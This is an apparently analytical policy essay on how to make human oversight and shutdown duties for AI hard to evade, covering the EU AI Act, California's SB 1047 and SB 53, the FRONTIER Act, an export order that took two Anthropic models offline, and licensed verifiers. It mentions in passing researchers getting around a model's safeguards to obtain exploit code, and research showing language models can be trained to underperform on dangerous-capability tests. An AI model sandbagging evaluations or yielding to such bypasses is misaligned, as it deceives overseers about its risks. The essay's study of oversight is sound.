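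The test needs enough cases. A reviewer who catches only half of all errors has about a one in 18 chance of catching at least eight out of ten planted errors. With 100 planted errors, the chance of catching at least 80 is negligible. To detect discrimination, the inspector would also need pairs of applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's gender.

Airports already use this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them, and EU aviation security rules set requirements for the software. In hiring, an employer that spends $250,000 on careful review, as in the earlier example, could plant 1% more applications for only $2,500 in recruiters' time, though preparing realistic cases would cost more.

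Such tests could make a common rule effective. If inspectors recognise one rubber-stamping firm in ten, the fine has to exceed 210 to outweigh the gain of 21, but it only has to exceed 42 if they recognise half.

### Do AI rules require these tests?

The EU's AI Act requires some testing but doesn't prescribe shutdown drills or planted errors. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them and to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including the human oversight duties in Article 14. But oversight usually becomes nominal later, in the deployer's workplace, and the Act doesn't require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier note that providers only have to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of automation bias. An on-screen warning might be enough to meet that duty.

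Renda and colleagues had allowed four hours for an outside body to test each system's human oversight. The final Act instead lets most providers of AI for sensitive uses assess their own systems. Technical standards could still specify tests, but the European organisations writing the standards missed their August 2025 deadline. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

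American rules for medical devices come closer. Where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer test the device with at least 15 people from each group of intended users. The guidance can cover AI software that counts as a medical device, but the test checks whether people can use a product safely in a trial, not whether they stay attentive after months of work. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, applies more widely. It calls on organisations to assess their human oversight and have ways to deactivate a system, but it is voluntary and doesn't prescribe either test.

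Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it doesn't prevent harm or makes the harm worse. A company would then have to make the system safe in some other way or stop using it for that purpose, even if it had employed a supervisor for every decision.

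## Would one country's oversight rules send advanced AI to another?

No oversight mandate is known to have moved advanced AI from one country to another, though hardly any has been strict enough, or in force for long enough, to show whether it would. A mandate could move companies, product launches or customers. The evidence is strongest for launches. Companies have repeatedly kept AI products out of the EU for months, but mainly because of data protection and competition law. Many customers have switched to Chinese models, mostly to save money. No leading developer is known to have left California over its AI laws, but the governor vetoed the one bill with a shutdown duty.

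### Would companies have left California?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with some models that other developers built from them.

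Tech Policy Press's summary of the bill says developers would have needed this "full shutdown" capability before they started training a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The duty would therefore have covered models used only internally, which the AI Kill Switch Act would leave out. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off a customer who was training an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

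OpenAI warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about state regulation. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company that did business in California, wherever it was based. This made the bill largely a destination rule, in a state of about 39 million people. Wiener added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and had been wrong.

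Developers of open-weight models had more reason to worry. They would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers, but they would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause catastrophic harm. Anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a model would have had no duties under the bill, so the original developer might have been responsible for a dangerous version that a stranger made. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else could switch off.

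Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was used for something risky. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Earlier that month, he had said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The warnings may have influenced him, but because he vetoed the bill, nobody knows whether the companies would have left.

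A company's choice of headquarters can reveal little about the effects of AI law. In July 2024, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move from California to Texas, and gave a new state law on transgender pupils as the final reason. A month later he supported SB 1047, California's AI bill. A researcher who only counted departures might have wrongly blamed that bill for the moves.

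SB 53, the milder law that California has enforced since January 2026, has not caused a visible exodus of AI companies. Anthropic is still based in San Francisco, is valued at $965 billion and is preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI has also stayed in the city.

This is a weak test, because SB 53 mostly asks large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which the leading ones had already written voluntarily. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first violation that caused serious harm, so the maximum would have been at least $10 million for the models it covered. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, so a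 company that disliked it would gain little by moving to either state.

### Why AI products reach Europe late

A company can keep its offices where they are and simply not sell a product in a strict territory. This has happened often in the EU:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Offline in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch | Data protection |
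| Meta AI, an assistant | Postponed in June 2024, arrived in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Withheld from 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, reportedly data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, five months late | Competition law |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Arrived in October 2024, a month late | No specific law |
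| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Arrived in February 2025, over two months late | No specific law |
| ChatGPT Agent | Left out of the first release in July 2025 | No specific law |

None of these companies blamed a human oversight duty, and the AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. A company could still delay a product because it expects a future rule, but it would have little reason to delay it by only a few months when the rule is still years away.

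The data protection cases were about how companies collect and use personal information. Italy's regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on people's data and did not check users' ages. Ireland's regulator said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard would protect privacy, and later asked Meta to delay training its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

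Apple blamed the delay of Apple Intelligence in Europe on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to make some of their products work with those of rivals. Apple said this could endanger its users' privacy and security. The way it released the features supports its claim that competition law was the cause. From October 2024, Europeans could use them in English on a Mac but not on an iPhone. The AI Act treats the two devices alike, whereas the Digital Markets Act imposed these duties on the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's. Apple was also in a dispute with the Commission over the law, so it may have delayed the features partly to pressure regulators.

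Meta's case resembles Amazon's drone tests in Canada, where Amazon had the same duty but got a faster decision. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with training its image models on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law, not with the AI Act. Britain has kept an almost identical privacy law, but Meta still planned to release the models there because it expected less uncertainty from British regulators. The delay in getting a clear answer therefore seems to have mattered more than the text of the law.

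The AI Act is a more plausible reason for the EU's exclusion from the voice mode's first release, since it bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. But the ban did not apply until February 2025, and OpenAI also left out Britain, where the Act does not apply.

Of these products, ChatGPT Agent is the most relevant to human oversight because it asks users to approve purchases. OpenAI said only that it was still working on access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. A rule requiring human approval probably does not explain the delay, since the product already had that kind of control.

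These cases are good evidence that companies will postpone a launch when a rule is expensive to follow or unclear, even in a market of 450 million people. Most of the products arrived within a year, so the main harm to European customers was the delay. The table leaves out products that companies abandoned without an announcement. Small firms are more likely to do this, because nobody reports on their cancelled launches.

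### Two models go offline

A government's order to switch off a model could also drive customers away. The US export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone, was close to a test of this, although it did not require human oversight.

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found in tests that many weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

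The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

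On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Did customers switch to Chinese models?

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, looked for an answer in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. It measured each company's share of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Adding up its figures for groups of companies gives this picture:

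| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (China) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The post concludes that most of what Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, a Beijing company whose open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in the week after the order. But the combined share of the five Chinese companies fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%. Z.ai may well have won customers from Anthropic, but it could also have taken nearly all of its new business from DeepSeek and other Chinese rivals. The starting figure of zero for Z.ai is too low, since the post's daily data imply that an older Z.ai model had a share of 1% to 2% in early June.

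Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the second week and the fourth, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens. Its other models stayed online, and few businesses could have come to depend on Fable in three days. The figures also don't separate foreign customers from American ones, who lost access too.

GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted customers without the order. It costs about a tenth as much as Fable, and a good cheap model can spread quickly. Chen and Soni, citing the research organisation RAND, reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the worldwide share of China's language models rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. No American model had gone offline then. One analyst they interviewed expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some work to GLM-5.2 and keep using American models for the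 rest.

The longer trend also suggests that users switched because of price. US models carried about 70% of OpenRouter's traffic in the summer of 2025 and about 30% a year later, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese models also gained among American firms, handling a record 58% of their tokens in mid-July 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* puts that share at under 10% a year earlier and names cost as the simplest explanation. Most of this shift happened before the June order and without any American oversight mandate.

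Token counts exaggerate how much money has moved. A million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). If all American tokens cost as much as Fable's and all Chinese tokens as much as DeepSeek's, a 60% Chinese share of tokens and a 30% American share would give Chinese companies only about 12% of the two countries' combined revenue. Many large companies also buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's figures don't include those purchases.

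### What foreign buyers did

Foreign governments and companies reacted strongly to the order, but mostly by making plans. Commentators in India proposed spending $5 billion a year on domestic AI and using open-source models more (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would have replaced one American supplier with another.

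European governments wanted independence but also wanted to regain access to the American models. At the G7 summit in June, several countries asked the US commerce secretary for a "trusted partners" arrangement that would restore their access, according to The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*.

Some European organisations announced that they were leaving American suppliers. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026) reports that the luxury group LVMH chose a French cloud provider and that France's domestic intelligence service would replace data tools from the American company Palantir. Neither announcement concerned a model like Fable, and both decisions probably took longer to prepare than the few days since the order. The intelligence service may need several years to change over.

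Large companies had often spread their risk already. Marchandon reports in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* that Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they used a mixture of American, Chinese and European models. Orange can run open-weight Chinese models on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off. Renault said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way, so a company may list a supplier whose models it barely uses.

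If foreign buyers wanted a domestic supplier, the French developer Mistral should have gained the most. A month before the order, its chief executive had warned the French parliament about dependence on American technology. But Nolan (2026) explains in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that Mistral's models were behind the best American ones and some Chinese ones, and that it still relied partly on American chips and cloud services. Independence can also be expensive. In a Reuters report on Euronext, an executive at the IT company Capgemini said that European cloud services could cost up to 40% more.

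The June order is therefore weak evidence that a shutdown drives customers abroad, and better evidence that it makes them look for a backup. A bank that keeps a Chinese open-weight model ready may never use it, but it can switch within hours if an American model goes offline again. American developers could lose more business in a second shutdown than in the first.

### Does restraint hand the lead to China?

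The usual argument against American oversight rules is that Chinese companies will not follow them and will overtake American companies that do. David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, drew this lesson from GLM-5.2: "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down" (quoted by Chen and Soni). If advanced AI brings military or economic power, a country that falls behind might not be able to correct its mistake.

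How much a rule matters depends on how long it delays American releases and how large the American lead is. In June 2026 DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, and in December the leading Chinese models were still some months behind. A law that delayed every American release by 60 to 90 days, as Amodei's waiting period might, could use up a third of a six-month lead or all of a three-month one. Requiring a shutdown mechanism would cause almost no delay, because engineers can build one while the model is in training.

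An approval requirement would mainly slow down a model's users, unless it also covered the agents that developers use for their own research. If it slowed that research by 10% while Chinese developers carried on as before, an American company would lose about five weeks of progress a year, and a three-month lead would last two and a half years. At half speed, the lead would be gone in six months. The argument about China is therefore strongest against strict rules for internal research, and much weaker against a requirement to keep an off switch.

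A destination rule would also bind Chinese companies that sell hosted models in the United States. American companies would then compete with them on equal terms at home, but not abroad, and not against open-weight models that customers run themselves.

Chinese developers have relied on foreign chips, which gives the United States another way to protect its lead. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). Chinese companies had used such data centres abroad to get around limits on importing chips. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Its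 newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, which would roughly cancel out the benefit to Moonshot of a 90-day delay in America.

But the chip rule is too recent to have shown any effect, and Chinese companies may need American chips less than they used to. Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. If so, chip controls can slow Chinese developers but can't be relied on to stop them.

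China also restricts its own companies through its rules on generative AI, and it may add export limits. According to Forkast, Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss barring foreigners from the most advanced Chinese models. If China did so, a foreign customer that had left an American supplier for fear of a shutdown could lose its Chinese supplier too. Any open-weight models it had already downloaded would keep working, but it might not get the next version.

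The American lead could still disappear, with or without an oversight mandate. Z.ai's founder said in June that his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on an important test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Opus 4.8 was weaker than Fable, so this result doesn't mean Z.ai had caught up with the best American model.

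Part of China's progress may also depend on American releases. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of copying their models by training on the output. If they are right, delaying an American release would also delay the Chinese models trained on it, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. This effect would weaken as Chinese developers got closer, because they would have less to copy.

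## Which designs make oversight hard to avoid?

An oversight duty is hardest to avoid when it binds someone who cannot relocate and depends on what an AI system is used for. A hospital that buys an AI agent has to stay near its patients, even if its supplier moves. Most other designs block one way of avoiding the duty but not another, so lawmakers would have to combine several.

### Tying the duty to the market

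A company gains little by relocating if its oversight duties depend on where its customers are. The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the Union, wherever they are based, and organisations in the Union that use them. It also covers providers and users abroad if the system's output is used in the Union, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

Without this output rule, a German bank could send its loan applicants' data to a company in India, which would run the scoring software and send back the scores. Nobody would have sold or used the software in Europe. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, calls this "AI-outsourcing". He distinguishes it from "AI-offshoring", in which the organisation that wants the output is also abroad. A company might use software at its Texas headquarters to rank applicants for a job in Madrid.

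The EU's data protection law mostly reaches foreign firms only if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) describes the AI Act's reach as much broader. The Act's output rule covers foreign firms whose AI systems produce output that is "used in the Union", but nobody has settled what that phrase means. Bartylla argues that where another EU law already covers an activity, such as lending or hiring, the output rule should reach only as far as that law does. He also thinks a provider should escape liability if it has done everything reasonable to prevent its output from being used in the EU, for instance by displaying warnings. A provider could abuse that defence by printing a warning and ignoring who its customers are. The output rule applies to AI systems but not to the general-purpose models behind them.

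Enforcement abroad is the main weakness. By 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the law did not apply to it. The Dutch authority said the earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and began examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

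Clearview had little to lose in Europe, but a company that earns a fifth of its revenue there has a reason to pay fines. The AI Act also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell a high-risk system there, which gives the authorities someone to contact. That duty seems not to apply to a company that sells only the system's output, so outsourcing may still make enforcement harder. The drawback of such a broad rule for European customers is that some suppliers will enter the market late or not at all.

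### Certifying countries

A single country may be too small a market to influence foreign developers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the political scientist Robert Trager and 11 co-authors proposed combining many markets through an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
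2. The body checks whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that were made with AI from uncertified countries or that contain it.
4. They also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. A country has to apply both trade restrictions to keep its own certificate.

The last step discourages a government from staying in the club while trading freely with countries outside it. In the earlier two-firm example, the first firm to move abroad earned 62 before moving costs of 10, compared with 40 if it stayed. If it lost a fifth of its sales to an import ban and its profits fell in proportion, it would earn 49.6 − 10 = 39.6, so it would stay. Not every country therefore needs to be certified.

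The proposal is modeled partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and countries can restrict flights from places with poor supervision. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards. Until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but couldn't add new ones, so even a well-run airline had a reason to want a better regulator.

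The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. The lists work largely because banks become wary of the countries on them. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when it is put on the "grey list".

Money laundering rules also show how certification can become a formality. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, but that many still struggled to make them work. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to judge how well countries enforce their laws, as well as whether they have passed them.

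The import ban would be difficult to apply to AI. A customs officer can identify a Mexican aircraft, but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Published model weights don't pass through customs. Countries would also have to defend the ban under trade law, which limits discrimination between trading partners.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. The body would have to be willing to refuse certification to the United States or China, and other countries would then have to restrict trade with one of their largest partners. If it certified both regardless of their rules, the certificate would mean little. The proposal could more plausibly keep smaller countries from becoming havens, as long as the leading AI powers have already agreed on a standard.

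### Federal floors and ceilings

Within one country, the national government can stop states from competing to have the laxest rules. It can set a floor, which every state must meet but may exceed, or a ceiling, which no state may exceed. A law that does both creates a single standard.

Suppose oversight costs a firm 10 in California and nothing in Arizona, and moving costs 7. The firm moves. A federal floor that costs 5 in every state reduces the difference to 5, so the firm stays and California keeps its stricter rule. A single standard at 5 removes the difference, but California has to halve its protection. The floor is enough to prevent the move as long as the remaining difference is smaller than the cost of moving.

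The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would set federal requirements for disclosing catastrophic risks, for outside audits and for reporting incidents, and bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas. States could still regulate the organisations that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

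The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause's text is less clear, because a court might decide that a law already in force does not impose a "new" obligation. The three areas also don't include a duty to be able to shut a model down, so California could apparently revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047 unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal law in some other way.

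The bill doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or human approval either. But it would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply even to a model the developer uses only internally, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover. Defying an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

Supporters of a ceiling want to spare companies from meeting several sets of rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that contradictory state laws could force a company to make separate products for different states. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono 2026), a blog post from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of rules costly and self-defeating. But the current state laws on frontier AI are so similar that this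 worry applies more to future laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

Opponents object to losing state protection before a federal replacement works. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* argues that the ceiling would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for federal auditors would take years to develop. ARI is an advocacy group that favours regulation, but the bill's deadlines support part of this argument. Large developers would have at least a year to publish a safety framework, and California could be unable to enforce its version in the meantime. Lawmakers could easily fix this by delaying the ceiling until the federal duties apply.

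The sponsors have already narrowed their proposed limit on state AI laws once. Their June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model for three years, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft would do more harm than good but considered it reasonable to replace state rules with equivalent federal ones. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

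A ceiling also stops a state from showing that a stricter rule works, which California did with car emissions. Congress long compromised by barring states from setting their own emission standards but letting California apply for a waiver and other states copy California. As a result, carmakers faced at most two standards instead of fifty.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

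### Requiring a result instead of a method

A law can require a person to watch an AI system, or it can require the system to be as safe as if a person were watching. Under the second kind of law, a firm may replace the person with a technical safeguard once it has proved that the safeguard works. The proposed Part 108 rule for drones moves toward this second approach by letting software do most of the watching for other aircraft.

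Cheaper, faster safeguards reduce the gain from every form of avoidance. In the two-firm example, a firm gained 22 by dropping human oversight, even after bearing 8 in harm from accidents. Suppose an automated safeguard prevents the same accidents but costs only 3, and is fast enough that dropping it would bring in only 4 in extra sales. Dropping it would change the firm's profit by 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, so the firm would keep it even without a law and would have no reason to move abroad or relabel its product.

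It is hard to prove that the safeguard works when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a firm needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use, and they can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. A small firm may find the testing more expensive than employing a supervisor, so the law should let it choose between the two.

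A result-based duty could also weaken human oversight. If every firm replaces its supervisors with similar software, one flaw could affect all the firms at once, and nobody might be left who knows how to step in. A separate shutdown duty would guard against this at little extra cost. The law could also require firms to compare the safeguard with attentive reviewers, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands and outperforming people like them is a low standard.

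How hard oversight is to avoid depends largely on how the law defines the required result. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Under a literal reading, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass even if it had a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be only $40 billion. The people harmed might also not be the people who benefit. ARI objects that developers would make this calculation themselves when deciding whether to release a model. An outside verifier would review the largest developers' safety measures but would apply the same definition.

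### Licensed private regulators

Governments often lack the expertise to judge technical safeguards. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed letting private regulators do much of this work. The government would set the required results and license several private regulators. AI companies would have to buy services such as risk assessments, monitoring tools or a complaints procedure from one of them. The regulators would compete on price and on how easy their methods were to comply with, but not on how far they met the government's goals.

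This could reduce relocation and oversight that exists in name only. Competition should make compliance cheaper, which lowers the gain from leaving, and a specialist might recognise rubber-stamping that an ordinary inspector would miss. A private regulator could also work in several countries. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later article on the idea, suggests that such a regulator could adapt its services to each country's requirements without global coordination, though the article accepts that the approach will not suit every situation.

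Companies could shop for the laxest regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. A US Senate investigation later found that more than 90% of the top ratings given in 2006 and 2007 to securities backed by risky mortgages had been downgraded to junk. Bullock expects Illinois's AI auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

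The FRONTIER Act would create a version of this market. A developer that has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier that is slow or incompetent. But a thorough verifier may be slow, and a developer racing its competitors would probably prefer a quick one.

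The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. That threat is weak when catastrophes are rare, because a lax verifier could go years without one. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Only a handful of developers would be large enough to need a verifier, so some verifiers might depend on a single developer for most of their income.

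Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make oversight much harder to avoid. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A government could assign AI verifiers in the same way, although this would remove most of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted.

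### Thresholds and how to get below them

Lawmakers use thresholds to spare small firms and harmless products, and each kind gives companies a different way out:

| Threshold | Why lawmakers use it | How a developer can stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | They can apply it before anyone uses the model | Train more efficiently, learn from a larger model's output, or let the model do more computing when it answers |
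| Revenue | It spares start-ups, and accountants can check it | Use the model internally, give it away, or put the sales in another company |
| Capability in tests | It comes closest to measuring the danger | Make the model do badly in tests, or add tools afterwards |

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any used for later modifications. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. If an ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today and training becomes twice as efficient every year, a developer will be able to achieve it with 10²⁶ in two years and avoid the law. King wants the department to be able to lower the threshold too.

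King also criticises the requirement that a developer exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold before the stricter duties apply. A research company could spend well over $10 billion without selling anything. This is plausible, since the start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by 2025 without a product. Applying the duties to developers that exceed either threshold would close the gap.

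The bill adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid oversight by dividing its business. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, but lawyers could use it until Congress corrected it. The emergency powers are harder to avoid, because an order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output.

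Capability thresholds avoid these problems but work only if developers don't cheat on the tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers could train language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on ordinary ones. Outside testers with access to the model's weights have a better chance of detecting this, because they can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

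The EU's high-risk list depends on a system's purpose instead, which covers small companies too but invites reclassification.

### An agent hosted abroad and sold to a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Lyon buys an AI agent from a company in Singapore. It runs on servers in Singapore, reads emergency patients' symptoms and decides who sees a doctor first. The AI Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, so from December 2027 the company would have to design the agent for human oversight and the hospital would have to assign competent people to supervise it. If the company sold the hospital only a ranked list of patients, not the software, the output rule should still cover it.

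The hospital can't ignore a French fine the way the company might. If the authorities can stop it from using an agent that breaks the rules, the hospital will ask for proof of compliance before signing the contract. Port inspections put pressure on foreign shipowners in much the same way.

The hospital can test whether its nurses can overrule the agent, but it can't easily tell whether the company in Singapore could shut the agent down. However, it can install its own switch that cuts the agent off from patient records and the hospital's network. This would protect its patients without foreign cooperation, although the agent would keep running for other customers. With the agent cut off, the nurses would have to rank patients themselves, so the hospital should practise working without it. The hospital would need the same backup if a foreign government ordered the company to close the service.

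If Singapore were certified, the hospital would not have to study Singaporean law. A licensed verifier could save more work by testing the agent once on behalf of all the hospitals that want it. Ideally, a health authority, not the company, would choose the verifier.

At first a nurse could confirm every decision. Under a result-based rule, the hospital might drop that step once it had shown that the agent made a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Showing this would take about 3,000 patients without such a mistake, or 20 days in a department that sees 150 a day. Nurses would rank the same patients independently, and doctors' later diagnoses would show which rankings had been right. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

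If the hospital were in Ohio, the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't cover a small Singaporean company that built its agent on someone else's model. Ohio could still require a nurse to confirm the agent's decisions, because the bill leaves states free to regulate organisations that use AI. ARI fears that loose drafting could lead courts to block some state laws that protect patients, so Ohio would be safer placing the duty on the hospital than on the developer.

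The hospital could also replace the agent with an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would still be responsible for supervising that model. The duty is harder to enforce when a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a free chatbot on a private phone, because the hospital may never find out.
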